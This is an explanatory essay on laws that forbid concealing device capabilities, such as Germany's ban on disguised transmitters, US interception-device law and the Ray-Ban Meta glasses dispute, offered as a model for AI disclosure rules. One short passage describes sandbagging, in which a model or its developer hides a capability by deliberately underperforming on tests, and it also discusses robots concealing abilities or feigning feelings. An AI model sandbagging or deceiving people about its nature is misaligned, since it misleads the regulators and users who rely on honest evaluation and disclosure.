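# Laws against concealed device capabilities as a model for AI disclosure rules

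## What does it mean to regulate concealment rather than function?

Some laws leave a technology legal but forbid hiding it. In Germany, for example, a shop may sell a microphone but not one built into a pen. US federal law also restricts recording devices made for secret use. Newer laws on artificial intelligence similarly put few limits on what a system may do but restrict what its makers and operators may hide from other people. A 2018 California law deals with online bots that pass for people, and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

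Whether this is a good way to regulate AI depends on the alternatives, and those are easier to see with something simpler than AI.

### One camera, four rules

Take a video camera about the size of a coat button, and a legislature that is worried about secret filming. It has four options. (The camera rules here are invented illustrations, though some have real relatives.)

A legislature could ban small cameras outright. Such a ban is a *function rule*, which forbids or limits what a product can do, whether or not the product deceives anyone. It is easy to enforce because the regulator only has to show that the object records video and that the defendant made, sold or had it. She can do that by presenting the object in court, and she doesn't have to identify a victim. But the ban would also take cameras away from surgeons and from parents who use baby monitors.

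A regulator could leave the camera legal and punish secret filming. That is a *use rule*, which punishes a harmful act whatever tool the offender used. The regulator then has to prove that someone filmed another person without consent, in a place where the law protects her, and probably that he meant to. Innocent uses stay legal, and the rule covers a phone propped on a shelf as well as a button camera. But people rarely complain about cameras they never find, so the rule is weakest against the offenders who are best at hiding them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, faced this problem with spyware. According to law professor Woodrow Hartzog's *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), the agency reasoned that consumers could not reasonably avoid surveillance that was invisible to them. It also took action against a company that sold the software and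 showed customers how to install it on other people's computers.

A *concealment rule* leaves the capability legal but forbids hiding it or disguising what the product is. For example, a shop may sell a camera but not one disguised as a pen. The regulator again needs only the object, but she has to prove that an ordinary person would mistake it for something else or, in some versions, that its maker designed it for secret use. This is harder to prove, and courts can disagree about it. California has a rule of this type for harmless objects that look dangerous. A 2004 law bars the public display of toy guns unless they are clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers do not mistake them for real ones. The computer scientist Toby Walsh cites this law as a precedent for AI in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015).

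Finally, the legislature could require a light that comes on whenever the camera records. This is a *disclosure duty*, a positive duty to tell someone a fact. The regulator must prove an omission, such as a light that is missing, too dim or placed where nobody looks. Much of the argument will be about whether the disclosure was good enough. Hartzog reports that, for advertising, the FTC considers whether a notice is big enough to see, easy to understand, placed where people will look and close to the claim it qualifies. Walsh points out that many US states, and countries including Australia, Canada and Germany, impose a similar duty by requiring notice before someone records a phone call.

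Concealment rules and disclosure duties overlap, and people often confuse them, but a device can comply with one and break the other. A black box with a visible lens and no recording light satisfies a rule against disguise but breaks a rule that requires a light. Roughly the reverse is true of a pen with a bright red recording light.

### Nature and capability

A camera's operator has one fact to hide, but an AI system's operator has at least two: that the system is not human and what it can do.

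Hartzog's example of hidden nature is a set of bots on the dating app Tinder. They chatted like other users, mentioned that they were still recovering from last night, and then recommended a mobile game. The reverse happens in what robotics researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, where a hidden person operates a robot that seems to act on its own. People who don't realise that a human is listening may tell the robot things they would never tell a human. Experts can be fooled too. Walsh once explained to a friend how a self-service checkout could recognise fruit, guessing that an algorithm used colour and shape. The friend then pointed to a screen behind him, where a human operator was recognising the fruit.

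Hidden capability is different, because everyone may already know that the device is a machine. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes the philosopher John Danaher's definitions of three kinds of robot deception. In *external state deception*, the robot gives a false signal about the outside world, which is ordinary lying. In *superficial state deception*, it suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals one that it has. Danaher considers the hidden kind the gravest, and *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) gives betrayal as the reason, since a robot can use concealed abilities to manipulate someone who had no cause to be on guard.

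There is some evidence that ordinary people agree. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three short stories, one for each of Danaher's types, and asked for a rating from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve). In the hidden-capability story, which received an average rating of −74.6, a guest in a rented holiday house sees a cleaning robot at work and does not know it is recording video. A shop robot that complained about sore muscles scored −39.3. On average, people approved of a care robot's lie to a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon, rating it +22.7. Participants also rated the filming robot the most deceptive, at 78.3 out of 100, with the other two near 60.

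These numbers deserve some caution because there was only one story per type, and secret filming in someone's lodgings would probably score badly whoever did it. None of the stories involved a machine posing as a human, so the experiment can't compare hidden capability with hidden nature. The results do matter for law, because a concealment rule has to bind somebody, and most people who read about the filming robot also blamed the person who had put it there. Of those 161 readers, 111 blamed the owner or manager of the house for deception, and only 32 said that nobody besides the robot had deceived anyone.

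A system can also be honest about being an AI and still mislead users in other ways. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) sets out four levels of humanlike presentation. At level 0, a machine makes no claim to be like a person. At level 1, it has humanlike features but reminds people that it is "just a robot". At level 2, it talks as if it had its own aims and lets users draw their own conclusions. At level 3, it claims feelings or a lasting self. The paper recommends level 1 as the standard for most applications. A chatbot that says it is an AI and later says it will miss the user has told the truth about its nature but, by the paper's account, deceived the user about its inner life. A rule that only required chatbots to disclose that they are AI would not cover the second statement.

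### The user, the bystander and the regulator

It also matters who doesn't know about the concealed capability. The *user* is the obvious case, such as someone chatting to a bot on Tinder. A *bystander* is someone whom the device affects but who neither bought it nor uses it, such as the holiday guest or the driver behind an autonomous car. Walsh was most concerned about the driver. He suggested that in fog, such a driver could follow more closely if they knew that the car in front could detect a clear road by radar, and he was surprised that Nevada's 2011 law allowing autonomous vehicles on the road did not require them to identify themselves.

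The *regulator* is the third party that concealment can harm. A defeat device, for example, is a part or program that makes a car's emission controls work less well in normal driving than in tests. It is meant to deceive the testing laboratory, so the driver may be happy with the car. The AI counterpart is *sandbagging*, in which a model or its developer hides a capability by deliberately lowering the model's performance on a test.

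A disclosure that works for a system's user can be useless to a bystander or a testing laboratory. A sentence in the terms of service may in principle reach the user, but a guest in the house never sees it and would need a light on the robot or a sign on the door. Neither would help a testing laboratory, which has to see the system behave as it does in ordinary use. The first arguments for rules against machine deception mostly concerned users and bystanders.

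### The case for targeting concealment

Some of this argument predates today's chatbots. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) lists principles for robot design, including that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", and urges turning such principles into binding requirements with specific technical means.

A year later Walsh proposed a Turing Red Flag law. The name refers to Alan Turing, whose 1950 test of machine intelligence depends on whether a computer can pass for a person, and to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to carry a red flag in front of a motor vehicle. The proposal combines a rule against concealment with a duty to disclose. Designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any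 interaction. When Walsh asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny my current existential status". He doubted that this fooled many people, but thought it set a dangerous precedent.

Walsh names his proposed law after the red flag required by the 1865 Act, though he grants that the Act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited. He wants to keep the warning without the restriction. The main attraction of rules against concealment is that they allow legitimate uses to continue. Driverless cars, voice assistants and automated earnings reports all stay legal, so long as nobody passes them off as something else. Walsh names two uses that would not survive. He concedes that robots that pose as humans might make better companions for the elderly, and that an AI that pretends to be a person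 might make interactive fiction more engaging. Both uses depend on the pretence, so forbidding concealment comes close to forbidding the uses themselves.

Hartzog started from an existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive trade practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, to the consumer's detriment. The definition doesn't mention any particular technology. In 1914 Congress considered listing the unfair practices but decided against it, because people would keep inventing new ones and the drafting would be "an endless task". As a result, the FTC could apply the law to print advertising, then radio, then television without a new statute each time, and Hartzog expects the same for robots. A legislature that tries to list every function an AI must not have faces the same drafting problem that Congress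 avoided.

This is a good argument for broad standards over lists, but it doesn't establish that the standards should target concealment rather than function. The FTC's power over unfair practices, which doesn't require deception, is about as broad as its power over deceptive ones. A specific statute against disguised cameras also still has to define "disguise".

Hartzog also draws on the FTC's account of why it intervenes. The agency says that it acts when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to consumers deciding freely, and that it does not aim to second-guess the wisdom of their decisions. Applied to AI, this means that the state only has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine and can then choose. It need not decide whether talking to one is good for them. Walsh imagines a recorded message that would give people this choice by telling callers that they are about to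 deal with a bot and can press 1 for a person. The argument is strongest when people have such an alternative. In Rosero and colleagues' story, the guest could not cancel the booking, so a notice about the robot's camera would have left him with little to do except close some doors.

Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), in *Averting Robot Eyes*, extended the idea to household robots, and from what a machine is to what it can do. They proposed five design principles. Most come from ordinary privacy practice, such as collecting as little data as possible, but one is "honest anthropomorphism". The column *Block that metaphor* (2018) traces the opposite term, "dishonest anthropomorphism", to their article. A clear case would be a robot that turned its painted eyes away while a camera in its chest kept filming. Nobody would mistake the robot for a person, but its eyes would still mislead, because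 people take averted eyes as a sign that they are not being watched.

Frank Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics* (2020), made the point a general rule: robots and AI "should not counterfeit humanity". He addressed it to the people who build robots, whereas the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov addressed his laws to the robots. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human being, and Pasquale asks whether that would allow self-driving cars, which might prevent many thousands of deaths but put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work. His own rule does not require weighing those effects. Labeling a humanlike robot as a machine would not be enough to satisfy it, since he sees little to gain and plenty to lose from putting software into humanlike bodies in hospitals or schools. A separate rule would extend disclosure to the people behind each system by having it indicate who created,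 controls and owns it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted much harsher law. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and proposed outlawing both making them and passing them along. The ban on passing them along adds people who neither built the system nor ran it. Taking counterfeit money as his model, Dennett proposed a watermark like the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes. He also wanted phones and computers to detect it and warn the user, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who removes it. Danaher, replying on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, found Dennett's argument hard to work out. He accepted that there were legitimate reasons for concern, but thought it more debatable whether the arrival of counterfeit people was bad.

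The opposing view is that disclosing a harm does not remove it. In Hartzog's hypothetical, a family knows that its robot vacuum cleaner is a machine but may still pay for a software upgrade when it coughs and says it will die without one. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* (2020) uses the term "partial deception" for cases where people respond emotionally to a machine even though they understand what it is. A rule that only ensures they understand this does not address their emotional response.

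## How do bans on disguised surveillance devices work?

A *disguised-device ban* is a law against making, selling or owning recording equipment, such as a hidden microphone, that passes for something else or that someone built for secret use. The United States adopted one in 1968 and West Germany in 1986, long before the proposals for concealment rules on robots and chatbots. Both bans are still in force, so there is a record of how regulators, prosecutors and judges have applied them. The German ban depends mostly on what people near a device can tell about it, while the American ban depends mostly on what the device's design is mainly useful for. Officials have also applied the bans to products that don't look much like spying equipment, including a talking doll in Germany and satellite television decoders in the United States.

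### What German law forbids

The German ban is section 8 of the TDDDG, the federal act on data protection in telecommunications and digital services. Until 2021 it was section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, and older articles use that number. In the English translation in DATUREX's *§ 8 TDDDG*, a device has to meet four conditions before the ban applies:

1. It is a piece of telecommunications equipment.
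2. It imitates another object or wears the disguise of an everyday one.
3. The disguise, or the way the device works, makes it particularly suitable for secretly listening to private speech or taking someone's picture.
4. Secret listening or filming is its intended purpose.

The first condition limits the ban to wireless equipment, as Möllers, Vogelgesang and colleagues explain in *Mit Schirm, Charme und Kamera*. A pen with a hidden microphone is illegal if it transmits but legal if it saves its recordings to a memory card, and online shops offered plenty of pens and watches that recorded to a card. The researchers consider the possible justification that an eavesdropper can leave a transmitter in place and listen from elsewhere, but has to come back for a memory card. They are not persuaded, because someone who spies on people in his own home or office can fetch the card whenever he likes.

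The second condition also leaves a gap, because an ordinary bug, meaning a tiny microphone with a transmitter, is legal as long as it doesn't look like something else. Building it into an everyday object is an offence, because that counts as manufacturing a banned device. Möllers and colleagues wonder whether a person who fixes a bug inside a car has turned the whole car into an illegal transmitter, and whether the same applies to a phone that streams video from inside a pizza box.

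The fourth condition raises the question of whose intention counts. A manufacturer could claim that its camera pen was meant as a pocket document scanner. Möllers and colleagues argued that courts should therefore judge the object and ignore the maker's stated intention. Paragraph 2 of section 8 now takes roughly this approach. A device counts as intended for secret recording, in particular, if the person affected cannot clearly recognise the recording function while the device is in its intended use. That person may well be a bystander, so the manufacturer can't rely on the buyer having read about the function in the manual.

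This paragraph makes the regulator's job much easier. If a visitor can't tell that a lamp is filming her, that fact largely shows that the lamp is a disguise, that it suits secret filming and that secret filming is its purpose. The old section 90 had no such paragraph. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Regelung des Datenschutzes und des Schutzes der Privatsphäre* (2021), the federal government's bill that moved the ban into its present act, added it. The government described its changes to the ban as slight adjustments of wording and clarifications.

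Section 8 also forbids merely owning such a device, with strict exceptions. An heir who inherits one must either make it permanently unusable or give it to someone with permission to hold it. A collector may keep one only after removing an essential part and sending the regulator their name and address, a description of the device and a credible statement that they want it purely for their collection. Authorities can grant exemptions for public safety, teaching and research, and investigators may use the devices within their legal powers. Nobody may advertise a device to the public as suitable for secret listening or filming.

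The criminal penalties are narrower than the ban. Under section 27, as translated in DATUREX's *§ 27 TDDDG*, anyone who makes such a device or puts it on the market faces a fine or up to two years in prison, or up to one year if the offence was negligent. Possession is still unlawful, but it is no longer a crime as it was under the old law. The Bundesregierung proposed this change so that consumers would not become criminal suspects after legally buying a connected product in another EU country. The bill let the regulator enforce its orders with penalty payments of up to €1 million.

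### How the ban grew

Before 1986, West Germany already banned secretly recording private speech, but victims struggled to find a well-hidden transmitter or prove that anyone had used it, as is usual with bans on use. The legislature therefore banned the devices themselves, as the lawyer Thomas Schwenke (2017) recounts in *§ 90 TKG*. It had in mind what Germans called "mini-spies", such as microphones with transmitters inside cigarette lighters and ballpoint pens.

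The legislature widened the ban as technology changed. In 2004 it added devices that take pictures. In 2012 it extended the ban from transmitters to other telecommunications equipment, with laser microphones as the main example. An eavesdropper points the laser at a window, which vibrates when people speak inside the room. The vibrations alter the reflected beam, and a receiver converts these changes back into sound. Because the device picks up speech with light instead of radio, the drafters thought the older wording was too narrow.

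The wider wording could have covered many products, so the 2012 drafters added the condition about intended purpose. They explained that the ban should apply only to devices that had no worthwhile purpose from the outset and obviously served only to listen or film in secret. A microphone in a cigarette lighter fits this description. In 2017, the regulator had to decide what to do about a toy that didn't fit it, because the toy listened to children in order to answer them.

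### The Cayla doll

My Friend Cayla was a doll that answered children's questions. When a child spoke, a microphone with a range of about a metre picked up the words, and the doll sent the recording by Bluetooth to an app on a phone up to ten metres away. The app forwarded it to the manufacturer's server in the United States, where software interpreted the question and found an answer online. A pendant around the doll's neck was supposed to light up whenever the microphone was on, but the light didn't work with some Android phones, and a setting in the app turned it off. A law student, Stefan Hessel, analysed the doll and concluded that section 90 prohibited it.

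The Bundesnetzagentur (2017), the Federal Network Agency that enforces the ban, agreed. In February of that year it announced that Cayla was illegal in Germany and that it had already removed dolls from the market with distributors' help. It warned that such a toy could transmit a child's conversations without the parents' knowledge, and that anyone nearby could listen in if the manufacturer had not secured the Bluetooth connection. A company could also use the toy to advertise to the child or the parents, the agency said.

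The agency did not ask shops who had bought the doll, and it planned no proceedings against parents, whom it trusted to make sure the doll posed no risk. It left criminal liability to prosecutors. Possession was still a crime in 2017, so a parent who knew about the announcement and kept a working Cayla could in principle have faced prosecution. The agency had been stricter with more obvious spy equipment. In April 2016, according to Möllers and colleagues, it took action against more than 70 sellers of spy cameras, first getting the online platforms to delete the offers and then contacting sellers and buyers, who had to destroy the cameras.

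Schwenke reached the same conclusion as the agency about the Cayla doll. People don't expect a doll to contain a transmitter, he reasoned, so the doll is a disguise. The setting that turned off the pendant was enough to make the doll illegal. He thought that even a reliable light would not have made it legal, because a doll's clothes can cover its neck and blinking toys are not unusual.

He also asked how far a manufacturer should be responsible for tampering, since anyone can tape over a warning light and almost every smart device would be illegal if that counted. He judged a product by what it can do as sold. If an owner tapes over the light or an expert hacks the microphone, the product remains legal. But if the manufacturer supplies a way to switch off the light, or leaves a fault that an average user could exploit without tools or special knowledge, the product is illegal, even if the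 manufacturer didn't intend this. Cayla would have been legal with a clearer signal and a button or wake word to start the microphone. Mattel's Hello Barbie already used a button.

### From spy tools to smart products

Within about a year the agency had also banned children's smartwatches that let someone listen in. According to CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?*, a law firm's commentary on the decision, the watch's app had a function designed for listening, and the agency found that parents had used it to monitor their children during lessons. The teachers and other pupils, unlike the parents, did not know the watch could do this.

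Robot vacuum cleaners followed. In its advice for Christmas shoppers, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023) warned that a vacuum cleaner is illegal if it can secretly send images or sound to its owner's phone. The deciding factor is whether a light or a sound shows that it is recording. A year later the Bundesnetzagentur (2024) extended the warning to pet feeders with cameras or microphones. (Camera glasses appear in both warnings.) It was still finding old-fashioned spy gadgets as well, among them a flower basket with a camera and an electric shaver that shot video. But it used the same two-part test for all of these products in both years. A smart everyday product is illegal if

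- it can record sound or images without people noticing, and
- it can send them wirelessly to another device.

Compared with the four conditions in section 8, this test barely requires a disguise. A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera really is a vacuum cleaner, but the agency treats a product's everyday appearance as the disguise and asks only whether people can tell that it is recording. In practice, this makes the concealment rule close to a disclosure duty, because a manufacturer can usually make the product legal by adding a light or a sound. Under this test, the cleaning robot that filmed the holiday guest in Rosero and colleagues' story would be illegal in Germany if it gave no signal and could send its video wirelessly.

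A light may be insufficient or unnecessary, depending on the device. CMS reports that the agency considered a light on a toy car too weak a warning that the car was filming. Drones usually escaped the ban because people generally know that they carry cameras. Schwenke says the same of mobile phones, and he argues that the signal has to be clearer the less common a device is and the less people know about what it can do. A product can therefore become legal without any change to its design, because the public has got used to it.

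CMS's main complaint is that the agency applies the ban more broadly than its 2012 drafters intended. They wanted to ban devices whose only purpose was secret recording, whereas the agency acts when secret recording is merely possible. The firm has a point about the drafters, but it presents their explanation as part of the statute when it comes from the notes to the bill. The enacted text refers only to a device "intended" for secret recording, which leaves more room for the agency's view.

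Schwenke addressed the same worry, that a law against spy tools could be applied to ordinary smart products. He thought that smart televisions could still count as disguised listening devices in 2017, and perhaps Amazon's voice-controlled speakers and voice-controlled lamps too. Yet he concluded that the ban was justified and its scope limited, because a manufacturer can avoid it with a proper signal. He also rejected an exemption for products with a useful purpose, because the maker of a bugged pen could then add a feature that saved conversations to a notepad app and call the pen an office tool. He considered the drafters' remark about devices with no worthwhile purpose an estimate based on 1980s technology.

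Cases like the bugged pen, where people would be caught out, make Schwenke's argument persuasive, but it concedes much of what CMS says. The ban reaches ordinary products and is tolerable because they are cheap to fix, but people also have to notice the fix. Schwenke saw a further weakness, which is that he reads the ban as covering only devices that transmit sound, so a doll that turned speech into text itself and sent only the text would be exempt. In 2017 he thought this unimportant because speech recognition needed so much computing power that he did not expect devices to do it soon. Ordinary phones can now do it, and a full transcript of a child's conversations would be no less intrusive than a recording.

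### The American test of primary usefulness

The American ban, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2512*, covers devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for the surreptitious interception of communications, and doesn't mention disguise. It is a crime to manufacture, assemble, possess or sell such a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that it fits this description. The device or one of its parts must also have crossed state or national borders or gone through the mail, or be about to, which gives the federal government authority over the case. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, and the government may confiscate the equipment. Telephone companies and public authorities are exempt in the normal course of their work.

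Advertising is a separate, broader offence. A seller may not advertise any device, even an ordinary tape recorder, for use in secret interception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* explains that this applies even if the seller is promoting recordings that would be lawful because one party to the conversation has consented.

The senators who worked on the 1968 law gave examples of what they meant by "primarily useful". The best known is the martini-olive transmitter, a bug in the shape of a cocktail olive. Others were the spike mike, a microphone on a spike for listening through walls, and microphones disguised as wristwatches, cuff links, staplers and cigarette packs. Their report described the category as relatively narrow. A device would be illegal if features such as the spike or the olive shape made secret listening its predominant use, even if it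 also had some innocent use. Being small or adaptable for eavesdropping was not enough, and the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events would stay legal.

*United States v. Schweihs* (1978), a Fifth Circuit burglary case, showed how strictly courts could read the word "design". One night, the owner of a car repair shop and his brother saw one man run off and another, John Schweihs, hide under a car. Next to the car was an open telephone junction box that served the Wells Fargo office next door, and near it lay a homemade amplifier with alligator clips. Prosecutors argued that the burglars had planned to listen to the office's alarm line to learn whether they had set off the silent alarm. A jury convicted Schweihs of possessing an illegal interception device.

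The appeals court reversed the conviction. It accepted that Schweihs may well have built the amplifier for wiretapping and that he was using it that way when he was caught. But the judges noted that section 2512 does not punish secret use, and that both government experts had agreed the amplifier was not primarily useful for interception. It could just as well have boosted the sound of a radio or record player. The government then pointed to the amplifier's input capacitor, which let it draw on a line without a detectable drop in voltage. The judges replied that such capacitors are common in ordinary amplifiers, so this argument would make many household devices illegal.

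*Schweihs* shows the drawback of regulating a device rather than what people do with it. The same amplifier is legal whether a burglar or a hi-fi enthusiast has it, so prosecutors would need another law to punish the burglar.

### The decoder cases

The test became looser when prosecutors used it against pirate television. The VideoCipher II was a legal box that unscrambled satellite signals, but it showed paid channels only to subscribers. Sellers in Alabama modified it so customers could watch those channels for free. A jury convicted them under section 2512, although the box was not disguised as something else and nobody had used it to bug a conversation.

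In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Herring* (1991), three judges relied on *Schweihs* to throw out the convictions over modified satellite television decoders. They noted that anybody could lawfully use the decoder to unscramble about 90 percent of satellite television signals, that its software was 75 percent identical to the authorised version, and that another federal law already penalised the sale of pirate decoders. They also disagreed with a different appeals court, which had called such interception surreptitious because the broadcasters did not know about it. The judges wrote that one could say the same of Schweihs's amplifier, since the burglary victim would not have known about that either.

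The full Eleventh Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the convictions in *United States v. Herring* (1993). The court read "surreptitious" in its dictionary sense of secret and unauthorised, which fitted a box that let people watch paid channels without the broadcaster detecting it. To decide what the modified box was primarily useful for, the court compared it with the ordinary one. The modified box kept most of the legal functions, but a customer who wanted only those would have done better to buy the ordinary box, which cost much less and could be returned to the manufacturer for repair without exposing its owner. A jury could therefore conclude that people paid extra for the ability to intercept channels.

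Other appeals courts were moving the same way. In *United States v. Davis* (1992), the Eighth Circuit overruled its decision from a year earlier that section 2512 did not cover satellite descramblers.

I find it hard to reconcile the two readings of secrecy, but comparing the two boxes explains why Schweihs won and the decoder sellers lost. Both cases depended on what the suspicious feature added. The capacitor made an amplifier work better for anybody, whereas the change to the decoder was worth paying for only if the buyer wanted channels without a subscription. The same test works for software, and at least part of the difference in the decoders was in their software. But this kind of secrecy is very different from that of the martini olive. It depends on a distant company not knowing what people are watching, whether or not they are its customers, rather than on how the device looks to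 people nearby.

### How the two bans compare

The table applies each ban to the same six objects. "Probably" marks an inference from the wording and the cases.

| Object | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pen with a hidden radio microphone | Illegal | Illegal |
| Pen that secretly records to a memory card | Legal | Probably illegal |
| Tiny transmitter with no disguise | Legal until someone hides it in an everyday object | Marginal |
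| Doll that sends a child's speech to a server unnoticed | Illegal | Probably legal |
| Robot vacuum cleaner that streams video with no signal | Illegal | Probably legal |
| Decoder modified to unlock paid channels | Probably outside the ban | Illegal |

American and German law both ban the pen with a radio microphone, the case both legislatures had in mind, but they differ on products with a real everyday use. Cayla was mainly useful as a toy, which would count strongly in its favour under the American test but made no difference in Germany. A general-purpose AI assistant with a microphone would also do well under the American test, because the more things a product can do, the harder it is to show that secret listening is its main use. The German test is whether people can tell that the product is listening, which is as easy to apply to a product with a hundred functions as to one with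 a single function.

The laws also differ in what the accused has to know. Under American law, possession is a crime only if the person knows or has reason to know what the device is designed for. The Eleventh Circuit held in *United States v. Biro* (1998) that "reason to know" requires bad faith and that carelessness isn't enough. German law punishes careless manufacturers and sellers, and a German ban on a product doesn't depend on anyone being at fault. Schwenke explains that if someone discovers a defect in a product's warning light years after it went on sale, the product becomes illegal at that point, but nobody can face criminal punishment for the period before they knew or should have known about the defect.

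*Biro* also shows the kind of people American prosecutors pursue. The defendants sold bugs disguised as pens, calculators and wall plugs, some through a Florida chain called Spy Shops. The chain's catalogue offered a light bulb with a transmitter inside and noted that the bulb gave no light. One store manager handled the bugs with a piece of paper, apparently to avoid leaving fingerprints. He had an undercover agent sign a waiver stating that the device was for export. When the agent said he wasn't going to take it out of the country, the manager told him not to worry about it.

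The defendants argued that section 2512 was too vague and that nobody had prosecuted Radio Shack, the electronics chain. A defence lawyer had asked there for something to spy on a competitor and bought a transmitter for $19.99. The court rejected both arguments. It said Radio Shack's transmitter might be a marginal case, but newsreaders and singers also wear tiny transmitters. By contrast, the judges did not believe that anyone would pay $720 for a wall plug that only powered a lamp. They also saw nothing wrong with prosecutors concentrating on shops that attracted customers with illegal plans.

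These convictions required customs agents, undercover purchases, search warrants and a jury trial, and the appeal ended more than four years after the investigation began. To remove Cayla from the market, the Bundesnetzagentur only had to decide that the doll met the conditions of section 90 and get distributors to cooperate. It did not have to show that anyone had acted in bad faith or used a doll to spy on a child. This makes the German ban far faster against a product sold openly by a respectable company. It also gives the agency's interpretation of the law great weight, because a distributor that withdraws a toy after a warning never challenges the warning in court.

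## What happens when a disguised-device ban meets a mass-market AI product?

In 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur found no grounds under section 8 to ban the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which look like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, microphones and an AI assistant. Another German authority also tested the glasses, and the two agencies disagreed about how easily people can see the small white light on them.

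Meta sells the glasses with the eyewear brand Ray-Ban. A wearer can take photos, film, or ask the assistant about whatever is in view, for instance to translate a menu. The best-known model copies Ray-Ban's Wayfarer, and Köver (2026) reports in *Kann man Überwachungsbrillen verbieten?* that people can hardly tell the two apart. Worldwide sales have passed 2 million, according to Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *Mind the Gap*. Opticians' chains sell the glasses in Germany.

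Some wearers have allegedly used the glasses for the kind of secret filming that section 8 is meant to prevent. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) mentions two incidents involving women, one beside the Alster in Hamburg and one at the Oktoberfest in Munich.

Meta's glasses look like an everyday object and can send what they record to a phone, so they come close to what the ban describes. Their legality therefore depends mostly on whether people nearby can clearly recognise the recording function. The only sign of it is a white LED on the front of the frame. Meta made this light larger after the Irish data protection authority criticised the LED on an earlier version of the glasses, released in 2021.

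### Two inspections of one light

According to *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026), an article for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, the Bundesnetzagentur examined several Ray-Ban Meta models by eye, from various distances and in different lighting. It concluded that an uninvolved person could clearly recognise from up to five metres away that a wearer was recording them. Correctiv asked to see the agency's documentation, but the agency refused and said it had no current plans to publish it.

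The agency's decisions on the toy car and the Cayla doll showed that it does not accept just any light. But without the documentation, a manufacturer can't tell how bright a light has to be, and nobody can check whether the agency's inspectors tested the light in bright sunshine.

Thomas Fuchs heads the Hamburg data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta's services in Germany. In early August 2026, he said that an outright ban could be possible, according to *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026). Later that month, he told Correctiv that he could follow the agency's decision "in the abstract" but could also have imagined a different one.

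His authority published a 53-page report on 10 September. The fullest account of it in English is by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The investigators took apart a first-generation pair, which went on sale in 2023, and described how the light behaves on the second generation. They found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Elsewhere, only people who stood close to the wearer and looked almost straight at the frame could see it.

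The light also behaves differently depending on what the wearer is doing:

- When a first-generation wearer takes a photo, the light flashes brightly for about a second.
- During a video, the first-generation light alternates between dim and bright. The second-generation light alternates between off and bright, which the investigators found somewhat easier to see.
- When the wearer asks the AI about their surroundings, the first-generation light glows dimly and the second-generation light stays off.

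So the newer glasses give a better signal for video and no signal at all for AI questions.

The two authorities can't both be right about how visible the light is, unless they tested it in very different conditions. Hamburg's report doesn't resolve the disagreement because, as Nicolaus points out, it omits the distances and angles from which the investigators checked the light. It is still the better evidence, since it describes what the light does in each mode and where it fails, while the agency has published only its conclusion.

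The two authorities disagree partly because they were answering different legal questions. The Bundesnetzagentur considered whether the glasses are a banned device, while the Hamburg authority considered whether a wearer may film strangers with them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Hamburg authority concluded that wearers generally may not record people outside their close family and friends, because those people can't give informed consent to something they don't notice. Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, quotes the authority's view that the LED alone is not enough and that wearers would also need something such as a pictogram or a spoken warning.

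If both authorities are right about the law, shops may sell the glasses, but buyers may rarely use them to film strangers. The light keeps the product on the market even though it doesn't adequately inform the people being filmed. The Hamburg authority holds the wearer legally responsible for the recording, which leaves compliance to each wearer rather than to the company that designed the light. Rules on use are usually weak against filming that nobody notices.

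### Do people understand the light?

Both inspections were about whether people can see the light, but people also have to know what it means. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, commissioned a representative survey from the polling company Civey, in which 47 percent of respondents did not know what the white light on smart glasses meant. Another 14 percent wrongly thought it had something to do with the internet (Nicolaus, 2026, *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*). HateAid wants the glasses off the market, which is a reason for some caution. But *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about such devices by researchers without that aim, also found that many bystanders did not know what the light was for, as it lacked the familiar blinking red of a video camera.

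Wang and colleagues surveyed 525 people in China, some of them current or potential wearers and the rest possible bystanders. They first showed everyone where the LED was and explained its signals, yet only 41.3 percent of bystanders and 35.3 percent of wearers considered it sufficient. Common complaints were that the light is too small, invisible in bright surroundings and meaningless to people who don't know the product. Sound alerts were the most popular addition, supported by 71.7 percent of bystanders and 58.6 percent of wearers.

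These opinions don't show how often people miss the light. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review of research, notes the same limitation in a two-week diary study of 15 wearers, who reported that glare, distance and crowds could hide the indicator. The study did not measure how many bystanders detected it. A better test would have a wearer record people who don't know about the experiment, then ask them what they noticed. Unlike those people, an official who inspects the glasses already knows that there is a light and what it means.

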